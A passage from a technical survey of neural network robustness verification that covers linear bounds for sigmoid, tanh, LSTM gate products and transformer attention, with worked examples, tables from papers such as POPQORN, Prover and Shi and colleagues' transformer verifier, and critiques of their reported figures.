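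In their abstract, Zhang, Wu and colleagues report improvements of up to 251.28% in certified bounds, but that figure compares standard deviations. On one tanh network, NeWise's certified distances had a standard deviation of 0.0027 across images, against 0.0008 for DeepCert. They treat a larger spread as a sign of greater sensitivity to the input image, but it doesn't mean that the certified distances are larger. For sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, the largest gain in average certified distance is 96%, over the weaker tool RobustVerifier. On the same network, the gain over VeriNet is 61%.

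NeWise's results were mixed on ordinary networks, which have weights of both signs. It certified larger average distances than DeepCert and VeriNet on all 11 convolutional networks, by less than 7% on ten of them and by about 35% on the eleventh. On all nine fully connected networks, it certified smaller average distances than both, by 5% to 12%. The small example suggests that this is because endpoint tangents are exact at one end of the range and far from the curve elsewhere, so they suit networks in which most neurons reach that end together. Zhang, Wu and colleagues think convolutional networks may come closer to this because their neurons share weights.

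### Searching for tangent points

If no fixed rule is best for every network, a program can choose the lines for each network and input. König and colleagues do this with only two numbers, a starting position for the tangent points and a factor by which the program moves a tangent point outward until its line is sound. All neurons share these numbers, but their tangent points differ because their input ranges differ.

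An optimisation program called SMAC chooses the numbers. It tries a pair, runs the whole verification, records the lower bound on the margin, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next pair. König and colleagues allow 150 trials per image.

They report that the average lower bound improved over CROWN by a mean of 25% across 16 combinations of network and perturbation size. This mean includes one combination with a 184% improvement, where the average rose from −15.6 to −5.5. The median improvement is 12%. Each percentage is the change divided by the new value. Dividing by the old value, which is more usual, gives a mean of about 15%.

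Most of these averages are negative both before and after, and raising a bound from −15.6 to −5.5 doesn't certify an image because the bound is still negative. The number of certified images rose from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. This is a small gain for 150 verification runs per image, although the baseline was already strong on the sigmoid networks because CROWN had optimised its slopes there. CROWN had not optimised its slopes on the tanh network because the software didn't support doing so.

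### Slope optimisation

*Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes in CROWN's bounds. In its original setting, the verifier adjusts the slope of the ReLU lower line, now written α instead of λ, separately for every ReLU whose input range crosses zero.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the procedure. The verifier picks initial slopes and computes the output bound by back-substitution. The bound is a function of the slopes, so the verifier can compute its gradient and take a small step, changing each slope in the direction that raises the bound. It then moves any slope outside the interval from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end, and repeats. With zero steps and slopes of 0 or 1, the procedure is DeepPoly. Each step requires another full pass through the network.

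Every gradient step leaves the lines sound and affects only their tightness, so a poor step size does no harm beyond wasting time. The verifier can stop at any point and keep the best bound it has found.

For sigmoid, the adjustable number can be the position d of a tangent point instead of a slope. In the two-neuron example, the least-area lower line touches the curve at d = −0.917 and gives a bound of −0.075. Moving d to the left raises the line at −2, where its height affects the bound. The bound is 0.097 at d = −1.2, 0.228 at −1.5, and 0.307 at −2, the end of the range. A verifier that starts with the endpoint tangents already has the best lower line. It then moves the upper line's tangent point from 2 to 0.917, which raises the bound from 0.164 to the same 0.307.

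With more hidden layers this isn't guaranteed, because the problem is no longer convex and the result can depend on the starting point. Optimisation can also choose only among the lines that the bounding rule allows, and for ReLU the upper line is always the chord. In the ReLU network worked by hand earlier, the margin depended only on upper lines, so with the constant 2.5 the bound stays at −0.5 whatever the slopes are. Kern and colleagues, whose method for general activation functions is described later, also compare their optimised lines with those of α-CROWN.

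Current verifiers start by optimising slopes. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the α,β-CROWN verifier runs α-CROWN first and turns to branch and bound only if the result is inconclusive. During branch and bound, it also optimises a second set of variables, β, which carry information from each case split into the linear bounds. In experiments reported in *Beta-CROWN* (2021), optimising β had a greater effect than optimising the slopes, α, and optimising both worked best.

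### Bounding several neurons together

Separate lines fail in the ReLU example because the inputs of its two neurons, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, are related. With x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, the possible pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so they don't fill the square from −2 to 2.

The two chords treat the pairs as if they filled the square. Added together, they give

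> h1 + h2 ≤ ½(z1 + z2) + 2

On the diamond, a lower plane is enough:

> h1 + h2 ≤ ½(z1 + z2) + 1

The two sides of this joint bound are equal at all four corners. Since h1 + h2 is convex, it stays on or below the plane between them. Substituting z1 + z2 = 2·x1 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + x1, which is at most 2. With the constant 2.5, the minimum margin is therefore exactly 0.5. The joint bound completes a proof that earlier required four cases.

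*PRIMA* (2021) describes the same loss for a layer of n neurons. The tightest convex description of a single neuron is the convex hull of its graph, the smallest convex region containing every possible input-output pair. Combining the hulls of the individual neurons gives a region larger than the hull of the whole layer, and the excess grows exponentially with n. Better lines at single neurons can't remove this excess, because even the exact hulls lose the relations between neurons. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

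Computing the hull of a whole layer is intractable, so verifiers work with small groups of neurons. An earlier method for ReLU computed the hull exactly for groups of k neurons. Each neuron contributes an input and an output, so the hull lies in 2k dimensions, and the computation required severely limits the size and number of groups. *PRIMA* replaces the exact computation with a faster approximate one and also handles sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling, which returns the largest of several values.

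Computing joint bounds for every neuron still takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes them only for a small subset and uses adjustable single-neuron lines for the rest. It chooses the subset with the heuristics that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide where to split, because these already identify neurons whose separate lines are too loose. Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a verifier that combines bound tightening with case splitting, and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries than before, and its running time fell by 17%.

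## Two-variable bounds for LSTM gates

An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or short slices of a recording, one piece at a time. It carries information between steps in two lists of numbers, the hidden state h and the cell state c. At each step it computes gates, which are factors between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state it keeps and how much new information it adds. Each gate multiplies another quantity that also depends on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers.

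### The cell and its products

At step t, the cell forms four weighted sums, F, I, O and G, of the current input and the previous hidden state. Each sum has its own weights and constant. The rest of the cell is

> f = σ(F), i = σ(I), o = σ(O), g = tanh(G)
>
> c_t = f·c_{t−1} + i·g
>
> h_t = o·tanh(c_t)

Here f is the forget gate, i is the input gate, o is the output gate, and g is the candidate for new content. The formulas apply to each hidden unit separately.

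The sums are linear, so three products per unit remain. The forget gate times the old cell state has the form σ(x)·y. The other two, i·g and o·tanh(c_t), have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). A verifier can treat each form as one function of two variables. It knows a range for x and a range for y, which together make a rectangle, and it needs two planes that enclose the function over the whole rectangle:

> A_l·x + B_l·y + C_l ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ A_u·x + B_u·y + C_u

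### Why the one-variable method fails

The case analysis for sigmoid depends on where the curve is convex and where it is concave. With y fixed, σ(x)·tanh(y) is a sigmoid scaled by tanh(y), and a negative factor turns the curve upside down. When y = 1 and x is between 0 and 2, the function is concave in x, so its chord is a sound lower line. When y = −1, the function is convex over the same interval, and the chord is no longer a lower bound. At x = 1 the chord has height −0.526, which is above the function's value of −0.557. If the range of y contains zero, a single plane has to bound the function both where it is concave in x and where it is convex.

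The other product, σ(x)·y, is worse behaved. At every point it curves upward in one direction and downward in another, like a saddle, because the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives, −σ'(x)², is always negative. It is therefore neither convex nor concave on any rectangle, so we can't split its domain into convex and concave regions as the sigmoid proofs do.

### How error builds up over time

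LSTM verifiers usually unroll the network, treating each time step as another layer. Back-substitution starts at the last step. It replaces h_t with a plane in O and c_t, then replaces the two products inside c_t with planes, which gives an expression in the current input, h_{t−1} and c_{t−1}. It then repeats these substitutions for the step before.

A network with 32 hidden units and seven steps has up to 672 such products. Each replacement adds a gap to the final bound. The ranges also become looser at later steps, because the verifier computes the range of c_t from the planes of earlier steps. Loose early planes lead to wider rectangles later, which lead to still looser planes.

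### POPQORN: planes by gradient descent

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, presented what they describe as the first robustness guarantees for recurrent networks, including LSTMs. They first note that sound planes always exist, because the product is bounded on the rectangle and its minimum and maximum give two horizontal planes. To get tilted planes that fit better, *POPQORN* chooses each plane's three coefficients by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. Substituting the planes back through the cell then works as it does for lines.

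Computing these planes is slow. Their coefficients depend on the rectangle, which depends on the perturbation size ε. POPQORN finds the largest certifiable ε by binary search, so it needs new planes for every value it tries. On a server with 16 GPUs, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours for 1,000 samples on LSTMs with four steps and a day on LSTMs with 14, or roughly 4 and 23 GPU-minutes per sample.

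In their results, the gap between proofs and attacks also widens with the number of steps. The networks below have 32 hidden units and classify MNIST digits, each cut into as many pieces as there are steps. The distances are averages in the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance) and apply to each piece.

| Time steps | Certified by POPQORN | Smallest successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.232 | 1.332 | 5.7 |
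| 7 | 0.140 | 1.073 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 0.059 | 0.909 | 15.3 |

As the number of steps rises from four to 14, the attack distance falls by about a third and the certified distance by about three quarters. Part of the widening gap between them could come from weaker attacks on longer sequences, but accumulated error in the bounds is the more obvious explanation.

Because the input is a sequence, POPQORN can also certify a perturbation of a single word or frame. Ko and colleagues used this to look for the parts of an input that matter most. In a question that an LSTM classified as asking about a location, "mountain" was among the three words with the smallest certified distances. In handwriting recorded as pen movements, they found smaller distances for earlier points and suggested that these points influence the shape of the whole digit.

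That last pattern could also be an artifact of the bounds. A perturbation of the first frame passes through the planes of every later step, while a perturbation of the last frame passes through only one cell, so certified distances would be smaller for early frames even if all frames mattered equally. Single-frame attacks would help tell the two explanations apart.

### Prover: a sampled plane and an exact correction

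*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradient descent with a two-stage calculation. Its verifier, Prover, first finds a plane that is probably almost sound, then shifts it by exactly the amount needed to make it sound.

For the lower plane, Prover draws 100 random points from the rectangle and requires the plane to stay on or below the function at each of them. Among all such planes it picks the one with the smallest total gap at those points. Both the requirements and the gap are linear in A, B and C, so this is a linear program with only three unknowns, which standard software solves exactly. (The objective doesn't really need sampling, since the volume under a plane depends only on its height at the centre of the rectangle. The requirements do.)

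Between the sampled points, the plane may still rise above the function. Prover therefore looks for the minimum over the rectangle of

> D(x, y) = σ(x)·tanh(y) − (A·x + B·y + C)

Adding the minimum to C moves the plane until it just touches the function, lowering the plane if the minimum is negative and raising it if the minimum is positive.

A smooth function on a rectangle takes its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. With s for σ(x) and t for tanh(y), the slopes of D are

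> in x: s(1 − s)·t − A
>
> in y: s(1 − t²) − B

On the two edges where x is fixed, s is a known number, and the slope along the edge is zero when t² = 1 − B/s. On the two edges where y is fixed, t is known, and s solves the quadratic equation s(1 − s) = A/t. In the interior both slopes must vanish. Solving the first for t and inserting the result into the second leaves an equation in s alone:

> s⁴ − (2 + B)s³ + (1 + 2B)s² − B·s − A² = 0

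Fourth-degree equations have closed-form solutions. There are four corners, at most eight points on the edges and at most four in the interior, so Prover evaluates D at no more than 16 points and takes the smallest value. This is enough to establish soundness over the whole rectangle. For σ(x)·y, Prover needs to check only the corners and at most four other points, because the saddle shape rules out an interior minimum and the function is linear in y on the edges where x is fixed.

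Ryou and colleagues also prove that the plane's volume approaches the best possible as the number of samples grows. Their introductory example gives 0.04x + 0.46y + 0.01 as a lower plane for x between 0.4 and 1.6 and y between −0.79 and 0.62, but at the corner (1.6, −0.79) the plane's height is −0.29, which is above the function's value of −0.55. The equations above are correct, so either the printed coefficients or the printed ranges must be wrong.

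### One rectangle worked through

Take σ(x)·tanh(y) with x between −2 and 2 and y between −1 and 1. Its values at the corners are

| | x = −2 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 0.091 | 0.671 |
| y = −1 | −0.091 | −0.671 |

To keep the arithmetic short, use these four corners as the only samples. The centre of the rectangle is halfway between (2, −1) and (−2, 1), so no sound lower plane can be higher there than the average of −0.671 and 0.091, which is −0.290. One plane that reaches this height passes through those two corners and (−2, −1):

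> −0.145x + 0.091y − 0.290

At the fourth corner it is far below the function, so it meets all four requirements. We next check the remaining candidates for the minimum of D.

On the edge y = −1, t is −0.762 and the quadratic becomes s(1 − s) = 0.190. Its solutions, s = 0.744 and s = 0.256, correspond to x = 1.07 and x = −1.07. D is −0.031 at x = 1.07 and 0.031 at x = −1.07. On the edge x = −2, the zero-slope points are y = 0.53 and y = −0.53, and D is −0.010 at y = −0.53. The edges x = 2 and y = 1 have no zero-slope points within the rectangle, and the roots of the fourth-degree equation also give points outside it.

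The worst violation is therefore 0.031, at (1.07, −1). Lowering the plane by this amount makes it a sound lower bound, and its constant becomes −0.322 after rounding down.

The correction was avoidable, because some planes through (2, −1) and (−2, 1) are sound without it. Infinitely many planes pass through these two points, all with the same height at the centre, so four corners are too few to determine which one the linear program should return. A few more samples along the edges would have excluded the plane chosen above. The table compares that plane with two better choices and with the horizontal plane at the function's minimum. All four are sound, with constants rounded downward.

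| Lower plane | Height at the centre | Height at (−2, −1) | Height at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.145x + 0.091y − 0.322 (corrected) | −0.322 | −0.123 | −0.521 |
| −0.07x + 0.24y − 0.291 | −0.291 | −0.391 | −0.191 |
| −0.04x + 0.30y − 0.291 | −0.291 | −0.511 | −0.071 |
| −0.671 (horizontal) | −0.671 | −0.671 | −0.671 |

Because tanh(−y) = −tanh(y), a lower plane a·x + b·y + c gives the upper plane −a·x + b·y − c by symmetry.

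Even the best pair of planes is loose, with an average gap of 0.58. The function's values on this rectangle span 1.34, so the gap is 43% of what plain intervals would leave. For sigmoid alone on the range from −2 to 2, the least-area lines leave an average gap of 0.055, or 7% of the 0.76 span. More samples or better optimisation cannot narrow the planes' gap, because −0.290 is already the highest possible value at the centre.

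### Choosing planes for the whole network

The corrected plane has the largest average gap of the three tilted ones, but at (−2, −1) it is by far the highest. If the worst input for the margin puts a unit near that corner, this plane gives the best bound. Similarly, a proof failed with the pair of sigmoid lines that had the least area but succeeded with looser lines.

Prover's stronger variant therefore keeps five candidates for every lower plane and five for every upper plane. One comes from samples of the whole rectangle. The other four come from samples of triangular halves, two for each diagonal along which Prover cuts the rectangle. Prover corrects each candidate so that it is sound everywhere, and then uses a weighted average of the five:

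> λ_0·L_0 + λ_1·L_1 + … + λ_4·L_4, where no λ is negative and they add up to 1

If every L_k is at or below the function, so is their weighted average. The weights can therefore change freely without a new soundness check, just as the slope of a ReLU lower line can in α-CROWN. Prover runs gradient descent for up to 100 rounds to find weights that raise the bound on the margin, and stops early if the bound becomes positive. It repeats this for every rival class. POPQORN also uses gradient descent, but uses it to fit each plane to its own product, without regard to the margin.

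### How far Prover improved on POPQORN

Ryou and colleagues compared both variants with POPQORN on an MNIST classifier that has 32 hidden units and reads each image in seven frames. They perturbed one frame at a time on ten images and searched for the largest certifiable distance. Both variants certified larger distances than POPQORN across the frames, and the weighted planes did better than single planes. All three methods certified smaller distances for early frames than for late ones. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to approximation error passing through the later steps, whereas Ko and colleagues, who saw the same pattern on different data, interpreted it as a property of handwriting.

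For the first frame, the hardest one, the average time per image was 65 seconds with single planes, 348 seconds with weighted planes and 2,160 seconds with POPQORN. The claim that Prover is 33.2 times more scalable than POPQORN with single planes and 6.21 times more scalable with weighted planes is based on these times. Both figures are ratios of running time on one small network, so they don't show how much larger a network Prover could handle.

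The larger distances may come partly from how the two methods compare class scores, not only from the planes. POPQORN, as Ko and colleagues write its criterion, compares a lower bound on the correct class's score with an upper bound on the rival's. Prover bounds the difference between the two scores as one expression, which can certify more even with identical planes.

In a second experiment, Ryou and colleagues perturbed the whole image by up to 0.01 per pixel and added LSTM layers, with four frames and 32 units per layer. The figures are for the first 100 images that each network classified correctly.

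| LSTM layers | Certified, single planes | Certified, weighted planes | Time per image, weighted planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |

Each added layer reduces precision with single planes, but with weighted planes the certified rate rises slightly, from 91% to 95%. Ryou and colleagues suspect that the additional weights let the optimiser search more combinations. The rise is weak evidence, though, because the networks differ and the deeper ones may be more robust. The widening gap between the columns is stronger evidence, because both variants verify the same network in each row. At a perturbation of 0.013 on the two-layer network, single planes certified 39% of the images and weighted planes 89%.

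Going from four frames to seven with a single layer lowered the rates of the two variants to 56% and 63%. The number of products cannot fully explain the drop, because the three-layer network contains more products than the seven-frame one. Either error grows faster along the sequence than across layers, or the seven-frame network really is more fragile.

Prover also certified speech classifiers, which POPQORN was too slow to handle. One of them recognises 35 spoken words with two LSTM layers of 50 units. Prover certified 75% of the recordings against perturbations of −110 decibels relative to the recording's loudest point, and 46% at −100 decibels. A perturbation at −100 decibels is one hundred-thousandth of that peak, which is smaller than one step of 16-bit audio, so an ordinary sound file could not store it.

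### Bounds that a solver checks

Prover's correction depends on solving the slope equations by hand for each product. Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020), in *DIFFRNN*, needed bounds for a function where this was impractical. Their tool compares an LSTM with a compressed copy of itself, for example one with weights rounded from 32 bits to 16, and tries to prove that the two outputs stay close for all permitted inputs. For each product it has to bound

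> σ(x + d_x)·tanh(y + d_y) − σ(x)·tanh(y)

where d_x and d_y are the differences between the two networks. This expression always increases with d_y, so d_y can be set to an end of its range, but three variables remain.

DiffRNN searches numerically for the minimum and maximum of these products. The search can miss the true extreme, so DiffRNN uses dReal, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a formula with arithmetic constraints can be satisfied), to check whether the function violates the bound at any point. If dReal proves that no such point exists, the bound is sound. Otherwise DiffRNN widens the bound slightly and tries again. The resulting bounds are intervals, so they discard the linear relations that planes would keep.

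DiffRNN makes up for this by tracking the difference between the two networks directly. Mohammadinejad and colleagues built a network that subtracts the outputs of two identical copies of a recurrent network, so its output is always 0. POPQORN could not prove that this output stays below any threshold smaller than 2, while DiffRNN proved it for every positive threshold. Over their benchmarks, they report bounds 2.73 times more accurate than POPQORN's and a 60% gain in speed. POPQORN was not designed for comparing networks, so these figures are weak evidence about which tool is better at proving robustness.

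Having an untrusted search propose a bound and a solver prove it also works for functions other than LSTM products. Paulsen later used this method in LinSyn to get linear bounds for such functions. Du, Ji and colleagues instead derived bounding planes for LSTM products by hand, through a detailed case analysis, for their 2021 verifier Cert-RNN.

### LSTM verification since Prover

In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) still used Prover's planes when they verified models that read text in photographs, such as shop signs. They tested two models based on LSTMs and one on a transformer, each with 500,000 to 700,000 parameters, on six image datasets. The rates below are averages over the six datasets, for the first 200 correctly read images in each.

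| Design | Certified at ε = 0.001 | Certified at ε = 0.005 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LSTM layer | 97% | 40% | 49 s |
| Two LSTM layers | 91% | 29% | 92 s |
| Transformer | 97% | 55% | 14 s |

Shao and colleagues attribute the steeper decline of the LSTM designs to the products in the cell and to unrolling. The results by text length partly support this. For both LSTM designs, the certified share drops sharply beyond nine characters, and certification rarely succeeds for the two-layer design at 11 or more. The transformer predicts all characters in parallel, so a longer text doesn't add layers to its proof, and its decline is smaller. In the one-layer LSTM design, the verifier can also rule out fewer and fewer rival characters as it moves along the sequence.

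The LSTM layers in these systems have 64 hidden units and process the sequence in one direction. Text models used in practice often stack several bidirectional layers, which Shao and colleagues consider extremely challenging, if not infeasible, to certify with the methods of the time.

Splitting the rectangles is one way around the limit on single planes, because planes fit the function more closely over smaller rectangles. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) describes GenBaB, a framework by Shi and colleagues that extends branch and bound from ReLU to many nonlinear functions, including sigmoid, tanh and products of two variables. These are all the nonlinear operations in an LSTM cell. As with ReLU, the obstacle is the number of cases, because a long sequence contains hundreds of products to split.

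## Bounds for the operations inside a transformer

A transformer processes all positions of a sequence in parallel, so a verifier doesn't have to unroll it step by step as it does an LSTM. Attention moves information between positions by giving each one a weighted average of vectors from every position. Both the weights and the vectors depend on the input. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built what they describe as the first verifier for transformers, and much of the later work starts from their bounds.

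### The steps of one layer

A layer receives one vector per word. Three weight matrices turn the vector at position i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. These maps are linear, but the remaining steps are not:

| Step | Formula | Source of nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d, where d is the length of a query | products of queries and keys |
| Softmax | a_ij = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_i1) + … + e^(s_in)) | exponentials and a division |
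| Weighted sum | a_i1·v_1 + … + a_in·v_n | products of weights and values |
| Layer normalisation | (x − mean) / standard deviation | squares, a square root and a division |
| Feed-forward network | two linear maps with an activation function between them | ReLU or GELU |

Softmax turns the n scores of a position into positive weights that add up to 1. A layer usually runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

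For the feed-forward network, a verifier can reuse the known lines for ReLU. The attention scores and the weighted sum, like LSTM gates, involve products of two quantities that both depend on the perturbed input. The main models of Shi and colleagues use attention with a width of 256, split over four heads. For a 32-word sentence, one layer contains about 530,000 of these products, compared with 672 in the seven-step LSTM discussed earlier. Fitting every plane by gradient descent, as POPQORN does, would be far too slow, so Shi and colleagues looked for planes with a closed formula.

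Some of these products are easy to bound. If only one word is perturbed, the queries and keys at all other positions in the first layer are constants, and a constant times a perturbed quantity is linear. By the second layer, every position depends on the perturbed word, so both factors are uncertain in every product.

This mixing also adds a lot of computation to back-substitution. In attention, the output at each position depends on all n positions one step earlier, so the verifier has to compute coefficients for every pair of positions. In the other operations, the output depends only on the same position.

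### Planes for a product

Suppose x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product can't be negative either:

> (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0

Multiplying out and isolating xy gives a lower plane, here labelled A:

> A: xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

For an upper plane, start from (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0, which also holds everywhere on the rectangle:

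> xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

Shi and colleagues use these two planes. They need no search and no case analysis, and the derivation is also the soundness proof. But there is another lower plane, B, which follows from (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0:

> B: xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y

Similarly, (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives another upper plane, l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y.

Shi and colleagues call their parameters optimal because no sound lower plane leaves less volume between itself and the function. As with sigmoid, this volume depends only on the plane's height at the centre of the rectangle. Both A and B have the height (l_x·u_y + u_x·l_y)/2 there, which is the average of xy at two opposite corners, (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y). The centre is halfway between these corners, so any plane that is higher at the centre would rise above xy at one of them. A, B and every weighted average of the two are therefore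 equally good by this measure. Shi and colleagues also find equal volumes, through a longer case analysis, and "simply adopt the first one".

The average gap between xy and either plane is (u_x − l_x)(u_y − l_y)/4, so halving the widths of both ranges makes the average gap four times smaller.

For example, if x is between 0 and 2 and y is between −1 and 1, plane A is −x and plane B is x + 2y − 2.

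| Corner (x, y) | xy | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | 2 |

At the centre, (1, 0), xy is 0 and both lower planes have height −1. The upper planes, x and −x + 2y + 2, both have height 1 there. The average gap between a lower and an upper plane is 2, half the gap of 4 left by the plain interval from −2 to 2.

Plane A equals xy along the edges x = 0 and y = −1, and plane B equals it along x = 2 and y = 1. The rest of the network determines where the worst input lies, and therefore which plane is more useful. The table gives the lower bounds on two possible margins using A, B and their average, y − 1.

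| Margin | True minimum | Using A | Using B | Using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy + 2x + 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| xy − 2x − 2y + 4.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Plane A, plane B and their average all leave the same volume, but A proves a positive margin only in the top row, B proves one only in the second row, and the average proves neither margin positive.

Softmax also needs a division. Shi and colleagues considered bounding x/y with planes directly but found it harder, because a candidate plane's largest violation need not be at a corner of the rectangle. They are right about this, but their example puts the minimum of x/y minus the plane in the middle of the rectangle, which is impossible because x/y is saddle-shaped at every point, as σ(x)·y is. The minimum can lie partway along an edge where x is fixed and positive, because x/y is convex in y there. Shi and colleagues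 avoid the problem by bounding 1/y first and then the product of x and 1/y.

### Softmax in three steps

The bound for softmax combines an exponential, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential is convex, so the chord is a sound upper line and any tangent is a sound lower line. The tangent at d is

> e^s ≥ e^d·(s − d + 1)

The tangent at the midpoint of the range leaves the least area between the line and the exponential, but on a wide range it falls below zero at the left end, l. The lower bound on the sum of the exponentials could then be zero or negative, which would leave the sum's reciprocal without a finite upper bound. The tangent at a point d stays positive on the whole range exactly when d < l + 1, so Shi and colleagues set d to the smaller of the midpoint and l + 0.99.

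Adding these lines bounds the denominator. Its reciprocal is convex for positive numbers, so the chord again bounds it from above and the midpoint tangent from below. Finally, the planes for xy bound the product of one exponential and this reciprocal.

Each step takes its range from the bounds of the step before, so the errors build up. For example, suppose two keys have scores between −0.5 and 0.5. Each exponential is bounded below by the tangent 1 + s, where s is the score, so the lower bound on their sum is 1, although the sum never falls below 1.21. The range for the reciprocal then extends up to 1 instead of 0.82. When both scores are 0, each softmax weight is exactly 0.5, but the final lower and upper planes give bounds of 0.329 and 0.976.

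In this case a plain interval is tighter than the linear bounds. A weight rises with its own score and falls as the other rises, so evaluating it at two points gives the interval from 0.269 to 0.731. The linear bounds are tighter on narrower ranges. With scores between −0.1 and 0.1, the gap between them at the centre is 0.021, compared with 0.100 for the interval.

### Combining forward and backward passes

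CROWN works backward from the quantity to be bounded. A verifier can also work forward, keeping one lower and one upper linear function of the network's input for every neuron and updating them layer by layer. Forward passes take less computation but give looser bounds. Suppose one layer computes a = h + g and b = h − g, and a later layer computes a − b. The result is 2g, which doesn't depend on h. A backward pass substitutes the formulas for a and b before bounding h, so h cancels. A forward pass has already replaced a and b with separate bounds that each include the gap between the lower and upper bounds on h, and that gap remains in the bounds on a − b.

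Shi and colleagues use forward passes inside attention and back-substitution everywhere else. When back-substitution reaches the nearest attention layer, it substitutes the forward bounds for that layer's outputs, which takes it directly to the input. It therefore never carries coefficients from one position to another, which reduces the number of coefficient matrices by a factor proportional to n for n positions. The forward bounds need coefficients only for perturbed words, so the saving is largest when few words are perturbed.

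The comparison of the three methods used smaller models with a quarter of the usual width. Yelp contains restaurant and business reviews, and SST contains sentences from film reviews, all labelled as positive or negative. The distances are average certified ℓ2 distances for a change to one word's vector.

| Method | Yelp: distance | Yelp: time | SST: distance | SST: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
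| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The combination certifies almost exactly as much as full back-substitution in less than a fifth of the time.

### Layer normalisation

To bound the standard deviation, the verifier must bound the square of each coordinate's difference from the mean. If the range of that difference crosses zero, Shi and colleagues use the constant 0 as the lower bound for its square. When this happens at many coordinates, the lower bound on the standard deviation comes close to zero, and the upper bound on its reciprocal becomes very large.

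They solved this by changing the network. Their models subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy changed little, from half a percentage point lower on Yelp to one point higher on SST. Certification improved enormously. For a one-layer Yelp model with standard normalisation, the average certified ℓ2 distance was 0.13% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction. Without the division it was 48%. For a two-layer SST model, the share rose from 0.017% to 50%. (The raw distances are not comparable between the two designs, because with standard normalisation the nearest such word was about 15 times farther away in the Yelp model and about 25 times farther away in the SST model.)

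Bounding the squares separately gives looser bounds as the vectors get longer. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, calculates how much looser for the variance when the whole vector can move by at most ρ in straight-line distance. If one coordinate moves by almost ρ, the others must stay nearly still, but separate bounds let every coordinate move that far at once. For vectors with 768 coordinates, as in the language model GPT-2 small, this overestimates the second-order term of the variance by a factor of 767.

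Removing the division avoids the problem only for networks trained without it. A certificate for the modified network does not apply to a standard transformer, even one with the same accuracy.

### How much the first verifier could certify

For their main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers from scratch, without the division. They perturbed one word at a time in ten correctly classified sentences of up to 32 words and searched for the largest certifiable distance. To get an upper limit, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the prediction. The table shows averages in the ℓ2 norm.

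| Data and layers | Plain intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word | Linear bounds as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

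The distance certified with intervals shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each additional layer, so intervals are useless beyond the first. The distance certified with linear bounds also shrinks with depth, while the distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changes, so most of the decline probably comes from the bounds getting looser. The remaining gap between the two distances is harder to interpret because a perturbation can move a word's vector to points that match no word, and some of these may change the prediction at a much shorter distance than any real word does. The shares in the last column could therefore understate how close the verifier came to the true threshold.

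Shi and colleagues also used certified distances to find the words that matter most to a prediction, as Ko and colleagues had done for LSTMs. SST rates each word from very negative (0) to very positive (4), so a word's distance from the neutral rating of 2 shows how much sentiment it carries. Across 100 sentences, the words with the smallest certified distance, relative to the length of the word's vector, were on average 0.57 from neutral, compared with 0.01 for the words with the largest. When words were ranked by gradient instead, the averages were 0.47 for the top-ranked words and 0.40 for the bottom-ranked. For LSTMs, such rankings could be an artifact of errors that accumulate from early steps to late ones. This is less of a concern here because the one-layer transformer in the experiment treats all positions in parallel.

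### Tighter bounds for softmax

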